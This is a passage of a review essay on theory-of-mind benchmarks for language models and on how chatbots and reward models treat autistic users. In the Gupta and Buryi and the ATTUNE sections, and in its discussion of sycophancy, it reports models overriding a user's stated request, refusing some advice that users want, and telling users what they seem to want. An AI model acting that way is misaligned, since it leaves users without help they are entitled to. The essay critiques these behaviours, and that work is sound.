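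Even people without a clinical diagnosis don't always agree with the answer key. The Psychologist reports that in four later datasets, there was at least one photograph for which fewer than half the participants chose the target word. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, analysed nine samples of 558 to 9,267 people and could not find a pattern of abilities that explained the scores well.

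Some researchers still use the test for practical reasons. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* uses it partly because not all neurotypical adults get nearly full marks on it, whereas on many other tests they do, and partly because its scores correlate with scores on a test about a short story.

### How language models came to pass

In 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave five theory-of-mind tests to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B. Each model took each test 15 times, and about 50 people took each test for comparison. Every model scored almost perfectly on the false-belief test. GPT-4 did better than people on the Strange Stories, hinting and irony tests, but worse on the faux pas test.

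GPT-4 usually recognised that Lisa's remark would hurt Jill. But when Strachan and colleagues asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story didn't contain enough information. This is wrong according to the answer key, though it is a defensible reading of the text. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 gave the expected answer every time. They concluded that it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it not to make things up.

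LLaMA2-70B beat people on the same test, but probably not because it understood the stories better. Every story contains a faux pas, so a model that always answers that the speaker didn't know will get full marks. The researchers wrote new versions of the stories in which the speaker probably did know. LLaMA2-70B's answers to these did not differ reliably from its answers to neutral versions, whereas people and GPT-4 changed theirs.

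Strachan and colleagues excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia from the human comparison group, which probably removed many people diagnosed with autism or ADHD. The study's "human level" is therefore closer to a neurotypical level.

Attanasio and colleagues did include autistic people. They compared ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, with 51 autistic adolescents and adults and two groups of 54 non-autistic people, one group for each test. The table gives the average scores.

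| | Strange Stories (out of 13) | Naming emotions (out of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic people | 11.5 | 40.2 |
| Autistic people | 9.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 38 |

Stories about embarrassment accounted for more than half of the gap between the human groups in naming emotions. Whether a situation is embarrassing depends heavily on social norms, so this may be another case where people disagree with the answer key without misunderstanding the character. GPT-4's total score fell between the two groups' scores and did not differ reliably from either.

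GPT-4's scores gave little reason to call its theory of mind atypical. The researchers thought its writing style was atypical because its answers were long, repetitive and not always relevant, and they compared this style with that of some autistic people. The comparison is weak because the human participants answered with pencil and paper, which discourages long answers, while chatbots write at length by default. Each model also took each test only once. Even if a chatbot wrote like some autistic people, it would not necessarily understand them.

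In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) also used neurodivergent comparison groups, taken partly from other researchers' studies. They found that GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on faux pas tests and did better than people with autistic traits.

### The newer benchmarks

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models score close to the maximum on the classic tests. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 items covering 46 kinds of task. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both from late 2025, got more than 80 per cent right. Scores across all the models clustered between 90 and 100 per cent on the kinds of task used in earlier benchmarks.

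The models did much worse at working out what another person can perceive. Their median score was about 20 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent that guessing would give. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning first, so the result may understate what they can do.

The models were also weak on the "yummy-yucky" task, which is closer to preference learning. It tests whether someone who finds a food disgusting understands that another person may like it. The models averaged about 60 per cent on this task, compared with 95 per cent on another task about desires. Old models lowered the average, and Llama-2-7B scored below 20 per cent.

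Tong and colleagues built CogToM in a way that favours answers most readers would accept. Experts wrote the first examples, and GPT-5.1 generated most of the rest. Two graduate students, from a group of 42 in philosophy and artificial intelligence, then answered each question independently. When their answers differed from GPT-5.1's, the researchers revised or discarded the item. Like the filters on labellers' ratings, this removes mistakes but could also remove scenes that people interpret differently. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on their benchmark also measures agreement with human experts. They report the students' fields of study but not their neurotypes.

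Faux pas stories still seem to be harder than most. On one measure in *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 scored 73 out of 100 on them and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79, the lowest of each model's seven results.

Models can also improve by practicing a particular kind of question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of difficult stories on which two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, did only slightly better than chance. Training on similar stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The gain could reflect a better grasp of other minds or just familiarity with the format.

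### Whether passing requires a theory of mind

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) examined the internal workings of a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, as it answered false-belief questions. They found one group of components that tracked whether a representation differed from the current state of the world and another that retrieved the answer.

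The same pattern appeared when the model answered questions about outdated photographs. Suppose someone photographs a cat on a chair and the cat then moves to the bed. Saying where the cat is in the photograph requires ignoring where it is now, just as saying where Sally thinks her marble is requires ignoring where it is now. Since a photograph has no beliefs, the model could solve both problems without any mechanism specific to reasoning about minds.

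*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a dilemma that results like these raise. If the tests are valid, models that pass them have a theory of mind. If we reject that conclusion, we need to rethink the tests, including what we have learned from them about people.

Autism researchers faced a similar choice when autistic people passed theory-of-mind tests. According to Gernsbacher and Yergeau, some said these people must have used language or logic to "hack out" the answers. Researchers who now explain away models' success in the same way should have independent evidence of how the models reach their answers. Sahin and colleagues provide some evidence, but people may also use general abilities to understand false beliefs, so this finding doesn't prove that the model lacks a theory of mind.

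### What a high score shows about reading a neurodivergent user

As of December 2026, a preprint search finds no theory-of-mind benchmark for language models written by autistic people or featuring autistic characters, though one may exist. In Attanasio and colleagues' study, the autistic participants were a comparison group and answered questions about the same characters as everyone else, so GPT-4's higher score on Strange Stories does not show that it could understand those participants.

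A model's skill at tracking false beliefs should carry over fairly well to neurodivergent users. If a user doesn't know her train has been cancelled, she will go to the station whether or not she is autistic. A model that keeps track of what she knows can warn her.

High scores on tests of hints, faux pas and expressions are less reassuring, because a model can get them by learning how most people would interpret a scene. Suppose a user writes, "My flatmate said the kitchen was cold. What did she mean?" A model that has learned to look for hints may reply that the flatmate wants someone to shut the window. That will often be right, but if she tends to say exactly what she means, the model has invented a request. A test in which every remark is a hint can't reveal this mistake, just as the faux pas test couldn't reveal LLaMA2-70B's.

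The same habit could also affect how a model interprets its user. If she writes "The second paragraph is wrong," she may be annoyed or may just be reporting an error. Most people's interpretation is a reasonable first guess, but she may have meant something else.

None of the studies of language models described here measured how often models misread neurodivergent users in this way. To find out, researchers could ask autistic and non-autistic people to write everyday messages and explain what they meant, then score a model's interpretations against each writer's explanation and compare its accuracy for the two groups.

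## How language models respond to neurodivergent users

Most studies of how finished chatbots treat neurodivergent users measure how a model's advice changes when a user mentions a diagnosis, or collect users' opinions of the answers. These studies suggest that chatbots may misread neurodivergent users whether or not they disclose a diagnosis, though in different ways.

### Advice before and after a disclosure

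In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Caleb Wohn and colleagues wrote a dilemma to test each of 12 common stereotypes of autistic people, such as that they are introverted or uninterested in romance. In the introversion dilemma, a tired user asks whether to join her colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. Six language models each wrote 20 variations of each dilemma, for a total of 120 per stereotype.

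The same six models then chose between the two options in every dilemma, ten times for each of four versions of the user. One version said nothing about herself, one said she was autistic, one claimed the stereotyped trait ("I am introverted") and one claimed its opposite. This produced about 345,000 answers.

Disclosing autism reliably changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The table shows the four dilemmas where the advice changed most consistently. The percentages pool the six models' answers, using the counts in the paper's appendix.

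| Advice | Nothing disclosed | Autistic | Stereotyped trait | Opposite trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the invitation | 35% | 74% | 55% | 19% |
| Stick with a favourite | 42% | 82% | 69% | 31% |
| Skip the date | 34% | 46% | 54% | 33% |
| Avoid a confrontation | 36% | 43% | 44% | 45% |

In the first two dilemmas, the models were more likely to tell users to decline invitations if they said "I am autistic" than if they claimed the stereotype directly by calling themselves introverted, shy or even antisocial.

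The result for confrontation is much weaker. The relevant stereotype is that autistic people are dangerous, but users who called themselves dangerous and users who called themselves calm both got the cautious advice about as often as autistic users did. Perhaps almost any self-description makes these models more cautious about confronting a stranger. Including users who mentioned an irrelevant trait, such as being left-handed, would have helped to test this.

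The models did not apply every stereotype. They advised giving up on a hard problem at work 59 per cent of the time when the user disclosed nothing and 60 per cent when she said she was autistic. Disclosure also affected some models more than others. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of advising users to decline invitations rose from 16 to 74 per cent, while Qwen-3's rose from 44 to 75 per cent.

Developers have since replaced all six models, so these figures may not describe current chatbots. The test was also artificial, because language models wrote the dilemmas and the tested models had to pick option A or B. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot could suggest going for half an hour, or ask what the user was hoping for.

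### What autistic readers thought of the advice

Wohn and colleagues showed examples of these shifts to 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about them. One woman was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, while another participant thought the advice made some sense. One woman appreciated the caution because she did not want anyone to push her into burnout. A man objected that such advice keeps autistic people safe without helping them be themselves.

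Participants were more positive about the style of the answers. Several liked that the models gave autistic users more specific and concrete suggestions, although some found it condescending to assume that an autistic person needs extra help. These impressions came from a few examples the researchers had picked.

The models' explanations also influenced participants' opinions. One woman first assumed that a model's answer was condescending, then changed her mind when she read its explanation, which cited the user's comfort. Her second judgement may be too generous, because a model can generate a considerate reason for either option, and the reason doesn't show whether a non-autistic user would have received different advice. Finding that out requires comparing many answers, and in these dilemmas the difference was large.

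### Naming a neurotype and giving instructions

Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested two newer models, versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which their makers have also since replaced. The models answered 24 prompts under three conditions: with no background information; with a profile describing a neurodivergent user's neurotype, traits and preferred style of answer; and with the profile plus four instructions, one of which told them not to advise the user to mask or "seem normal". With four profiles, this produced 576 answers.

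Two AI judges rated how far each answer encouraged masking, from 0 (not at all) to 4. The table gives the average ratings.

| Model | No profile | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone made almost no difference to how much the models encouraged masking, while adding the instructions cut this score by 44 per cent for Claude and 36 per cent for GPT. The profile did change the models' writing style, leading them to use more headings and far fewer words like "maybe" and "perhaps".

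The drop in the third condition is unsurprising, since the instructions forbade what the judges were scoring. It shows that the models could follow the instructions, but not that users would be better off. In one prompt, a user whose boss keeps telling her to "read the room" asks how to force herself to act more normal. Without a profile, both models explained how to act like a neurotypical person in meetings. With the instructions, both rejected her aim and offered ways to work out what her boss meant.

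A low masking score can mean that the model overrode what the user wanted. Many people might prefer the second answer, especially given the harm that autistic people associate with masking, but a user who fears losing her job may have good reasons for wanting the help she asked for.

Gupta and Buryi acknowledge that they invented the profiles as test inputs and did not ask neurodivergent people to rate any answers. Both judges were the same kind of model as those they judged. The first condition, the baseline, had no profile to vary, so its 192 answers came from only 48 combinations of model and prompt.

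Some of the reported figures don't match. The judges' agreement about masking is 0.835 in the text but 0.808 in the table beside it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both are above the paper's cut-off of 0.67. A later passage gives average masking scores of 0.29 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT with instructions, which would make both reductions almost 50 per cent. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the result, but they make its size uncertain.

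The judges could not agree on which answers were infantilising or relied on stereotypes. Gupta and Buryi suggest that such answers were probably uncommon, because the scores were close to zero. However, judges who read one answer at a time would miss the kind of stereotyping that Wohn and colleagues found. For example, advising a tired person to stay at home looks harmless unless the judge knows that a non-autistic person would have got the opposite advice from the same model.

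### How a model portrays an autistic colleague

Models may give such cautious advice partly because they treat social contact as a strain for autistic people. To look for assumptions like this, Park, Beltran and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, one of the six models in Wohn and colleagues' study, play four students working on a group assignment (*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, 2026). In each of 120 simulations, one student was autistic and the others knew it. The students talked in pairs, and after each conversation the researchers asked both how it had gone.

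The simulated non-autistic students reported difficulties after 58 per cent of their conversations with an autistic student, compared with 43 per cent of those with another non-autistic student. The model often described the autistic student as needing patience, clear instructions and regular check-ins. It once suggested that a messy table might overwhelm an autistic student, a kind of concern it never raised about the non-autistic students.

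When the researchers asked about neurotype directly, the answers were lopsided:

| Question | Non-autistic student about autistic partner | Autistic student about non-autistic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Did you treat your partner differently because of their neurotype? | 77% yes | 39% yes |
| Did you have difficulties because of your partner's neurotype? | 35% yes | 76% yes |

In these simulations, non-autistic people do most of the adapting and autistic people have most of the trouble. Milton, however, had argued that autistic people do most of the adapting. The autistic students rated their treatment 9.2 out of 10, and the model often portrayed them as grateful for the support. Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent.

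The questions may have exaggerated these patterns. Asking a model whether it treated someone differently "because" of autism prompts it to write about autism, and the simulated students' descriptions already listed "autistic" among their personality traits. The figures of 58 and 43 per cent are better evidence because they came from a question that did not mention neurotype. But each simulation contained several conversations, and earlier ones influenced later ones, so the 1,336 answers to that question were not fully independent.

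A model that writes about a fictional autistic student in this way won't necessarily treat an autistic user the same way. But GPT-4o-mini was also one of the models that became much more likely to advise declining an invitation when the user disclosed being autistic. Its rate rose from 37 to 77 per cent. A learned association between autism and finding company difficult would explain both results, but neither study tested this.

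### What users say

Many neurodivergent people use chatbots despite these problems. *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens* (Carik, Ping et al., 2024) searched 61 Reddit communities for discussions of AI from November 2022 to January 2024. Only the communities about autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety had enough posts to analyse. The researchers read 1,653 posts and comments from these 27 communities.

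People described 20 uses, from planning tasks to rehearsing difficult conversations. Some used ChatGPT as a translator, to work out what a neurotypical person had meant or to give their own messages a suitable tone. Others complained that its answers were too neurotypical and did not reflect how they thought. They rewrote their prompts by trial and error and shared the versions that worked. Some worried that they would come to depend on the chatbot or lose contact with people.

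These posts show that the complaint exists, but not how common it is. People who post about a chatbot may have stronger opinions than those who just use it, and the study did not include neurotypical users, who also complain that chatbots misunderstand them. The posts also date from ChatGPT's first 14 months.

Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *It's the only thing I can trust*, asked 11 autistic workers to describe their own social difficulties at work to two apparent chatbots. One ran on GPT-4, and a person secretly wrote the other's replies. Nine of the 11 preferred GPT-4. They valued being able to ask about unspoken neurotypical rules without fear of the consequences. Many had previously relied on friends and relatives, which sometimes caused emotional strain.

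A job coach who specialises in training neurodivergent people then reviewed both advisers' answers. She saw the value of having help available at any time, but thought that GPT-4 made unfounded assumptions, including that the user was neurotypical, and that some of its advice could be harmful. She was also concerned that the workers seemed willing to accept that advice.

The study was small. If people had no real preference between the two advisers, at least nine of 11 would still favour the same one about 7 per cent of the time. The participants may also have been judging the presentation as much as the advice. According to Wohn and colleagues, they liked GPT-4's structured answers and earnest tone, which a person typing replies would struggle to match. The study relied on one coach to assess the quality of the advice, and that coach's views about what autistic workers should do may be wrong.

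The disagreement matters for preference learning because reward models learn from choices like the workers'. If the coach was right, training on those choices would reward advice that appealed to autistic workers but did not help them. If the workers were right, a developer who trusted the coach would replace what autistic people want with a professional's opinion of what is good for them. It would be better to follow the workers for a few months and see how the advice turned out than to ask either side.

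*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of autistic users, warns that using a chatbot as a translator can lead to "automated masking", in which the chatbot's wording displaces the user's own identity. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to make a blunt email sound friendlier, then sends the new version. A system that learns from what she accepts will conclude that she likes friendly emails, when she may prefer the blunt one and be masking only because her colleagues would object to it.

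### The dilemma of disclosure

An autistic user who doesn't mention her diagnosis may get advice that suits most people but not her, and if she does mention it, the advice may be based on a stereotype of autistic people. Which is worse depends partly on how many autistic users the stereotype fits.

Take the invitation to drinks. Let p be the share of autistic users who would do better to stay at home, and a the share whom the model tells to stay. If the model can't tell which users are which, then

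share given the wrong advice = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a.

In Wohn and colleagues' results, models advised staying at home 35 per cent of the time when users did not disclose autism and 74 per cent of the time when they did. If 60 per cent of autistic users would do better at home, disclosure reduces the share given wrong advice from 53 to 45 per cent. If only 40 per cent would, disclosure raises it from 47 to 55 per cent. Disclosure helps on average only if more than half of autistic users would do better at home, and nobody has measured that share.

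Even in the better case, the model gives the wrong advice nearly half the time. Real models should do better, because they can use other details in the message. But the calculation shows how little a model gains by changing its advice to a whole group. It would gain far more by finding out whether this user wants to see her colleagues.

The formula also treats both mistakes as equally bad. Going out when she should have rested might leave her exhausted for a day or two. Staying at home once does her little harm, but the harm adds up. If she is invited out every week and follows the advice, she will go out about 14 times a year instead of 34. Her colleagues may stop inviting her, and a system that learns from her behaviour will infer that she prefers to be alone.

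We can't make the same calculation for the opposite mistake, treating an autistic user as neurotypical. The Reddit posts and the job coach's review suggest that it happens, but nobody has counted how often default answers fail autistic users compared with other people. We therefore don't yet know whether models stereotype autistic users more often than they overlook their needs.

An answer can also both stereotype autistic people and expect them to act neurotypical. One of Wohn and colleagues' participants said that some of the advice "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics". For example, a model could assume that an autistic user finds parties hard, then tell her to prepare some small talk and remember to smile.

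Most of the 11 participants, including some of the harshest critics, said they would still disclose their autism when asking for advice about other people. One suggested asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. Another preferred to describe relevant traits instead of naming the diagnosis. "Loud bars exhaust me, but I like my colleagues" gives the model much more information about this decision than "I am autistic" does.

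Describing traits also has drawbacks. The user has to know which traits matter, explain them each time and trust the company with what she reveals. Describing them can also lead to stereotyping, as the large effect of the word "introverted" suggests. One participant preferred to disclose her diagnosis only in temporary chats, so that it would not influence later answers on other topics.

### Preference training or training text

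These studies measure the behaviour of finished models, and a stereotype in that behaviour could come from any stage of training. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text. It then usually learns from examples of good answers, and finally from preference training such as RLHF.

Some of this bias probably comes from the training text. Wohn and colleagues cite a study by Brandsen and colleagues that found stereotypes about autism in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. Embeddings can pick up such associations from which words often appear together, without anyone rating answers. Park and colleagues point out that most training text comes from non-autistic people, but they did not test whether this caused the patterns in their simulations.

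Stereotypes in the text don't seem to fully explain why disclosing autism changes a model's advice. Wohn and colleagues checked whether disclosure changed the advice most in the same dilemmas where a stereotyped trait did. The correlation was weak, averaging between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. They suggest that RLHF may have made models cautious in general, and that sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they seem to want to hear, may also contribute. A sycophantic model would assume that an autistic user wants permission to stay at home, and give it.

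This is plausible, because labellers may well prefer gentle, reassuring answers to someone who has disclosed a diagnosis. Pooling their choices would then train the reward model to favour reassurance for all autistic users. But Wohn and colleagues tested neither explanation. Elle's study of reward models gives some reason for doubt, because telling those models which group to represent had little effect on their scores. That study used opinion surveys and different models, so it is only weak evidence about advice.

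As with Rizvi and colleagues' rewriting test, researchers could separate the sources by testing one model before and after preference training. In the standard form of RLHF, the model earns reward for good answers but pays a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If training worked perfectly, the result for a choice between two answers would be

log-odds after = log-odds before + (difference in reward) / τ,

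where τ sets the strength of the penalty. A disclosure can change either term on the right. If it changes the log-odds before training, the cause lies in the text or the example answers. If it changes the difference in reward, preference training has added to the effect.

For example, Llama-4-Scout advised declining the invitation 40 per cent of the time without disclosure and 84 per cent with it, a rise of 2.1 in the log-odds. If the version from before preference training showed a rise of 1.5, preference training would account for the other 0.6, and earlier stages for most of the effect. Llama-4-Scout is one of three models in the study with publicly available weights, and outside researchers could attempt this comparison for any of the three whose developer has also released an earlier version. To confirm the cause, they would also need the reward model, so they could check whether it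 scores "stay at home" higher when the user is autistic.

Researchers could test for sycophancy more simply by rewriting the dilemma so that the user says she is tired but really hopes to go. If the model is sycophantic, it should encourage her to go whether or not she is autistic. If it still tells autistic users to stay at home more often than it tells other users, it is giving the diagnosis more weight than her stated wish.

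## Ways to allow for more than one kind of mind

A system can adapt to people who think differently without knowing anyone's diagnosis. It can estimate how each person makes decisions, record each person's preferences separately, or ask people directly. Other remedies change what people do: coaching those who talk to autistic people, recruiting different labellers, or agreeing on how an assistant should behave. The table shows which assumption each remedy mainly addresses.

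| Remedy | Assumption | Does it require knowing neurotype? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how each person decides | Choice rule | No |
| Use several rewards, or a personal one | Pooling of labels | No, but it requires several choices from each person |
| Ask people what they want | Prior, reading of cues | No |
| Coach the other person | Reading of cues | Yes |
| Recruit neurodivergent labellers and test authors | Pooling of labels, reading of cues | For labellers and authors, not for users |
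| Follow norms instead of preferences | Pooling of labels | Not for users, but for those who negotiate the norms |

### Learning how a person decides

Designers usually guess how people's choices go wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a machine could learn this from data. They trained a neural network to act as a person's planner, predicting what she would do given a map and a reward function. The algorithm then adjusted the reward function until the predicted behaviour matched what she did.

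Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what people want from how they decide, so the method needs extra information. In one version, the researchers supply some tasks where they already know what the person wants. In the other, the network starts as a perfect planner and then adjusts to fit the person's behaviour, which assumes she is fairly good at getting what she wants. Both versions assume she decides the same way in every task.

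The researchers simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small mazes. Some were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way. Half of the 12 also chose noisily. Acting on the inferred rewards earned 67 per cent of the maximum under the assumption of perfect choice and 80 per cent under the Boltzmann rule. With a learned planner, it earned 90 per cent if the researchers supplied some known rewards, 86 per cent if they assumed competence instead, and 3 per cent if they did neither.

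Shah and colleagues were still discouraged, because a neural network only approximates a planner. When the simulated person chose perfectly, an exact planner earned 98 per cent of the possible reward and the learned one about 87 per cent. They concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning people's biases.

Their full results are more favourable to the idea. Across all 12 kinds of people, the exact planner averaged 72 per cent, apparently because it made little allowance for noise. For noisy people who gave in to temptation, it earned 48 per cent, while the learned planner earned 98.5 per cent. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have beaten both, but the comparison did not include one.

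Assuming that people decide the same way in every situation may be a bigger problem for neurodivergent people. A planner trained only on the first choices that students with ADHD made in Katabi and Shahar's experiment would have misread their later ones.

*Supervised Reward Inference* leaves out the planner and trains a network to predict reward directly from behaviour, using examples in which researchers know both. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt to get the reward, so the network could learn from a gesture towards a cup. This method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test. But its guarantee holds only if users behave like the people in the training examples, so it would not cover autistic users if all the examples came from non-autistic people.

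### A separate β for each person

A simpler option keeps the Boltzmann rule but estimates β for each person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) estimates people's skill together with the reward function, and in one experiment its method did 30 per cent better on average than ordinary IRL.

β measures how closely a person's choices follow her preferences. Her choices show only β multiplied by the strength of her preference, so the method needs some way to separate the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a common version in which everyone shares one reward function and differs only in β.

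Fitting a separate reliability parameter, β, for each labeller makes disagreement look like unreliability. Suppose the system has learned that a softened answer is worth 1 unit more than a blunt one, but one labeller picks the blunt answer 70 per cent of the time. The β that best fits her choices is ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. If the method doesn't allow negative values, it will set her β to 0 and ignore her choices. If it does, it will treat her as reliably wrong and count each blunt answer she picks as evidence for the softened one. A separate β therefore helps people who want what others want but choose less reliably, and can harm people who want something different.

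A person's reliability, β, can also change with her surroundings, as it does for the woman choosing a seat in a loud bar. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets reliability depend on context, but this makes reliability harder to estimate because the system has to learn it together with the reward.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each person a separate β for each feature of a task. Suppose someone shows a robot how to clear a table and takes care not to break anything, but forgets about the noise. With a single β, the robot would conclude that she doesn't mind noise. With separate values, it can treat noise as something she may have overlooked and ask for another demonstration with noise in mind. It then uses the new demonstration to infer her preference about noise. This could help people whose attention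 lapses, as long as they can attend to the noise when asked.

Response times offer another way to measure how strong preferences are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate the average preference of a group of anonymous labellers who want different things. However, its method assumes that all labellers are equally cautious, so it would underestimate how strong someone's preferences are if they take longer out of caution.

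When designers can't estimate β, they have to guess. Simulations in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggest that guessing slightly too low does less damage than guessing too high.

### Several rewards, or a personal one

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method called LoRe, which gives each person her own reward model without training one from scratch. LoRe learns a small set of scores that everyone shares, then a set of weights for each person:

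personal reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

If one score reflected directness and another warmth, someone who likes blunt answers would have a high weight on directness and a low one on warmth. The system can estimate a new user's weights from only a few of her choices. But it can't represent a preference that the shared scores leave out. If hardly any of the original labellers minded heavy formatting, LoRe may have no score for it, and a user who finds it overwhelming would then have no way to teach the system that.

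LoRe requires a record of which labeller made each choice. Without that record, choices between pairs of answers may not reveal different groups of labellers. Suppose half the labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair will split 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random. If each labeller ranks all three answers, developers will see that only two of the six possible orders appear. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of at least three answers.

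Current reward models are not good at following different preferences, even when the user makes them clear. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 questions, varying how formal, concise, technical, objective and organised they were. They then wrote four versions of each question, each suited to a different answer. For a question about armed robbery, one version asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a workshop for teenagers.

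The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer out of four 49 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. But when Zhou and Li worded the same request in three different ways, that model ranked the four answers in the same order only 16 per cent of the time. Another model, almost as accurate, did so 58 per cent of the time. This inconsistency could affect people who phrase requests unusually, although the test used only wordings written by language models. The test also left out users' backgrounds, so the results don't show whether the models do worse for neurodivergent people.

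A system has to know something about the user when her question gives no hint of what she wants. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 2,830 pairs of answers for *Personalized RewardBench*. In each pair, one answer covered what a particular user cared about and the other avoided it. The best model's accuracy in picking the right answer varied by topic and was at most 76 per cent.

This score is less impressive than it looks, because Ma and colleagues told the models nothing about the user in the main test. Giving the models raw user profiles made them less accurate. A model could still do fairly well without knowing the user, because what one user wants overlaps with what most people want. Human raters also found the wrong answers somewhat less helpful in general, rating them about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for the right answers. A model that relies on this overlap will do worst for users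 whose wishes are unusual.

Models designed for personalisation reached only 68 per cent in the same test, but the dataset contained one question per user, which gave them little to learn from. But more data about each user may not be enough. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), reward models each trained on one user's data did worse on product reviews than a single model trained on everyone's.

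It is also unclear who should judge whether personalisation has worked. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores and human ratings of personalised answers. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, and the paper argues that the user herself should ideally be the judge.

### When people's questions reveal their preferences

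Letting users judge answers to their own questions can lead a reward model to tie a preference to the topic of a question rather than to the person asking. Suppose autistic users often ask a chatbot what a colleague meant and prefer literal answers, while other users mostly ask for recipes and prefer chatty answers. A reward model could learn to favor literal answers to questions about colleagues and chatty answers to requests for recipes. An autistic user who asks for a recipe would then get a chatty answer she dislikes.

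Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this confounding, because the same trait influences both the question and the preference. They simulated it with two groups of labellers, one judging whether answers were helpful and the other whether they were harmless. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt, the models could predict its preferences for those prompts. But when the researchers swapped the prompts, the models were right less than 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

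Accuracy improved as the two groups' prompts overlapped more. It improved further when the model had a separate output for each group, and again when training discouraged it from using clues about which group a prompt came from. But the researchers gave the models each labeller's aim, which developers usually don't know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest assigning prompts to labellers at random and asking them why they made their choices.

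Assigning prompts at random would separate a labeller's preferences about answers from the kinds of questions she usually asks. But she would have to judge answers to questions she might never ask, and she may have no real opinion about them. Asking for her reasons would help to reveal this. Her reasons could also show that she prefers literal answers to every kind of question, without anyone needing to know whether she is autistic.

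### Asking instead of inferring

Muniganti, Doctor and colleagues (2026), in *ATTUNE*, designed a profile that lets autistic users tell a chatbot how to talk to them. It has seven settings, each on a scale from 1 to 5: how literal the language should be, how long answers should be, whether metaphors are welcome, how much formatting is comfortable, how fast the conversation should move, how openly to name emotions, and how far to avoid giving orders. A program turns any setting other than 3 into an instruction. For example, a high setting for literal language becomes an instruction to be direct and avoid idioms.

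The researchers tested the profile on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, with four invented profiles and ten situations. The instructions alone made the length of the model's answers vary far more between profiles. Further training on 1,447 examples made the model better at avoiding orders.

However, an AI judge's average rating for helpfulness fell from 4.29 out of 5 without a profile to 3.19 with one, and training raised it only to 3.29. Muniganti and colleagues reply that a long answer isn't helpful to someone whom it overwhelms. This objection is reasonable, but one of their examples suggests that some helpfulness really was lost. When asked about rights to adjustments at work, the trained model named the main law and said the user could ask for reasonable adjustments. Someone preparing to negotiate with her employer would need more than that, even if she wanted plain text. The researchers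 suggest giving a short answer first and letting the user open the details.

No autistic people helped to design the profile or rated the answers, so the study shows only that the model followed its instructions. One of those instructions forbids advice to make eye contact or small talk, whatever the settings. Even a user who wants to practise small talk before an interview can't turn it off.

Asking also assumes that people know what they want. Someone who has masked for years may not know which habits are her own. People who have trouble identifying their emotions may find it hard to say how openly a chatbot should name those emotions. Preferences also depend on the situation. A user might want short answers when she is stressed and long ones about a favourite subject. Muniganti and colleagues acknowledge this and propose temporary settings for such cases.

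Other people know what they want but would rather not tell a company. Their settings might reveal a diagnosis even though they wouldn't have to name one. The researchers recommend keeping profiles on the user's own device and never sharing them.

Even so, asking users for the profile seems better than inferring it from what they write. When Muniganti and colleagues inferred settings from keywords in Reddit posts, only half of the settings they checked were right. A user can also see and correct mistakes more easily in a profile she filled in herself than in a hidden estimate. A system could start with her answers and check them against her behaviour. If she has asked for short answers but keeps requesting more detail, it could ask whether she wants to change the setting.

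### Coaching the other person

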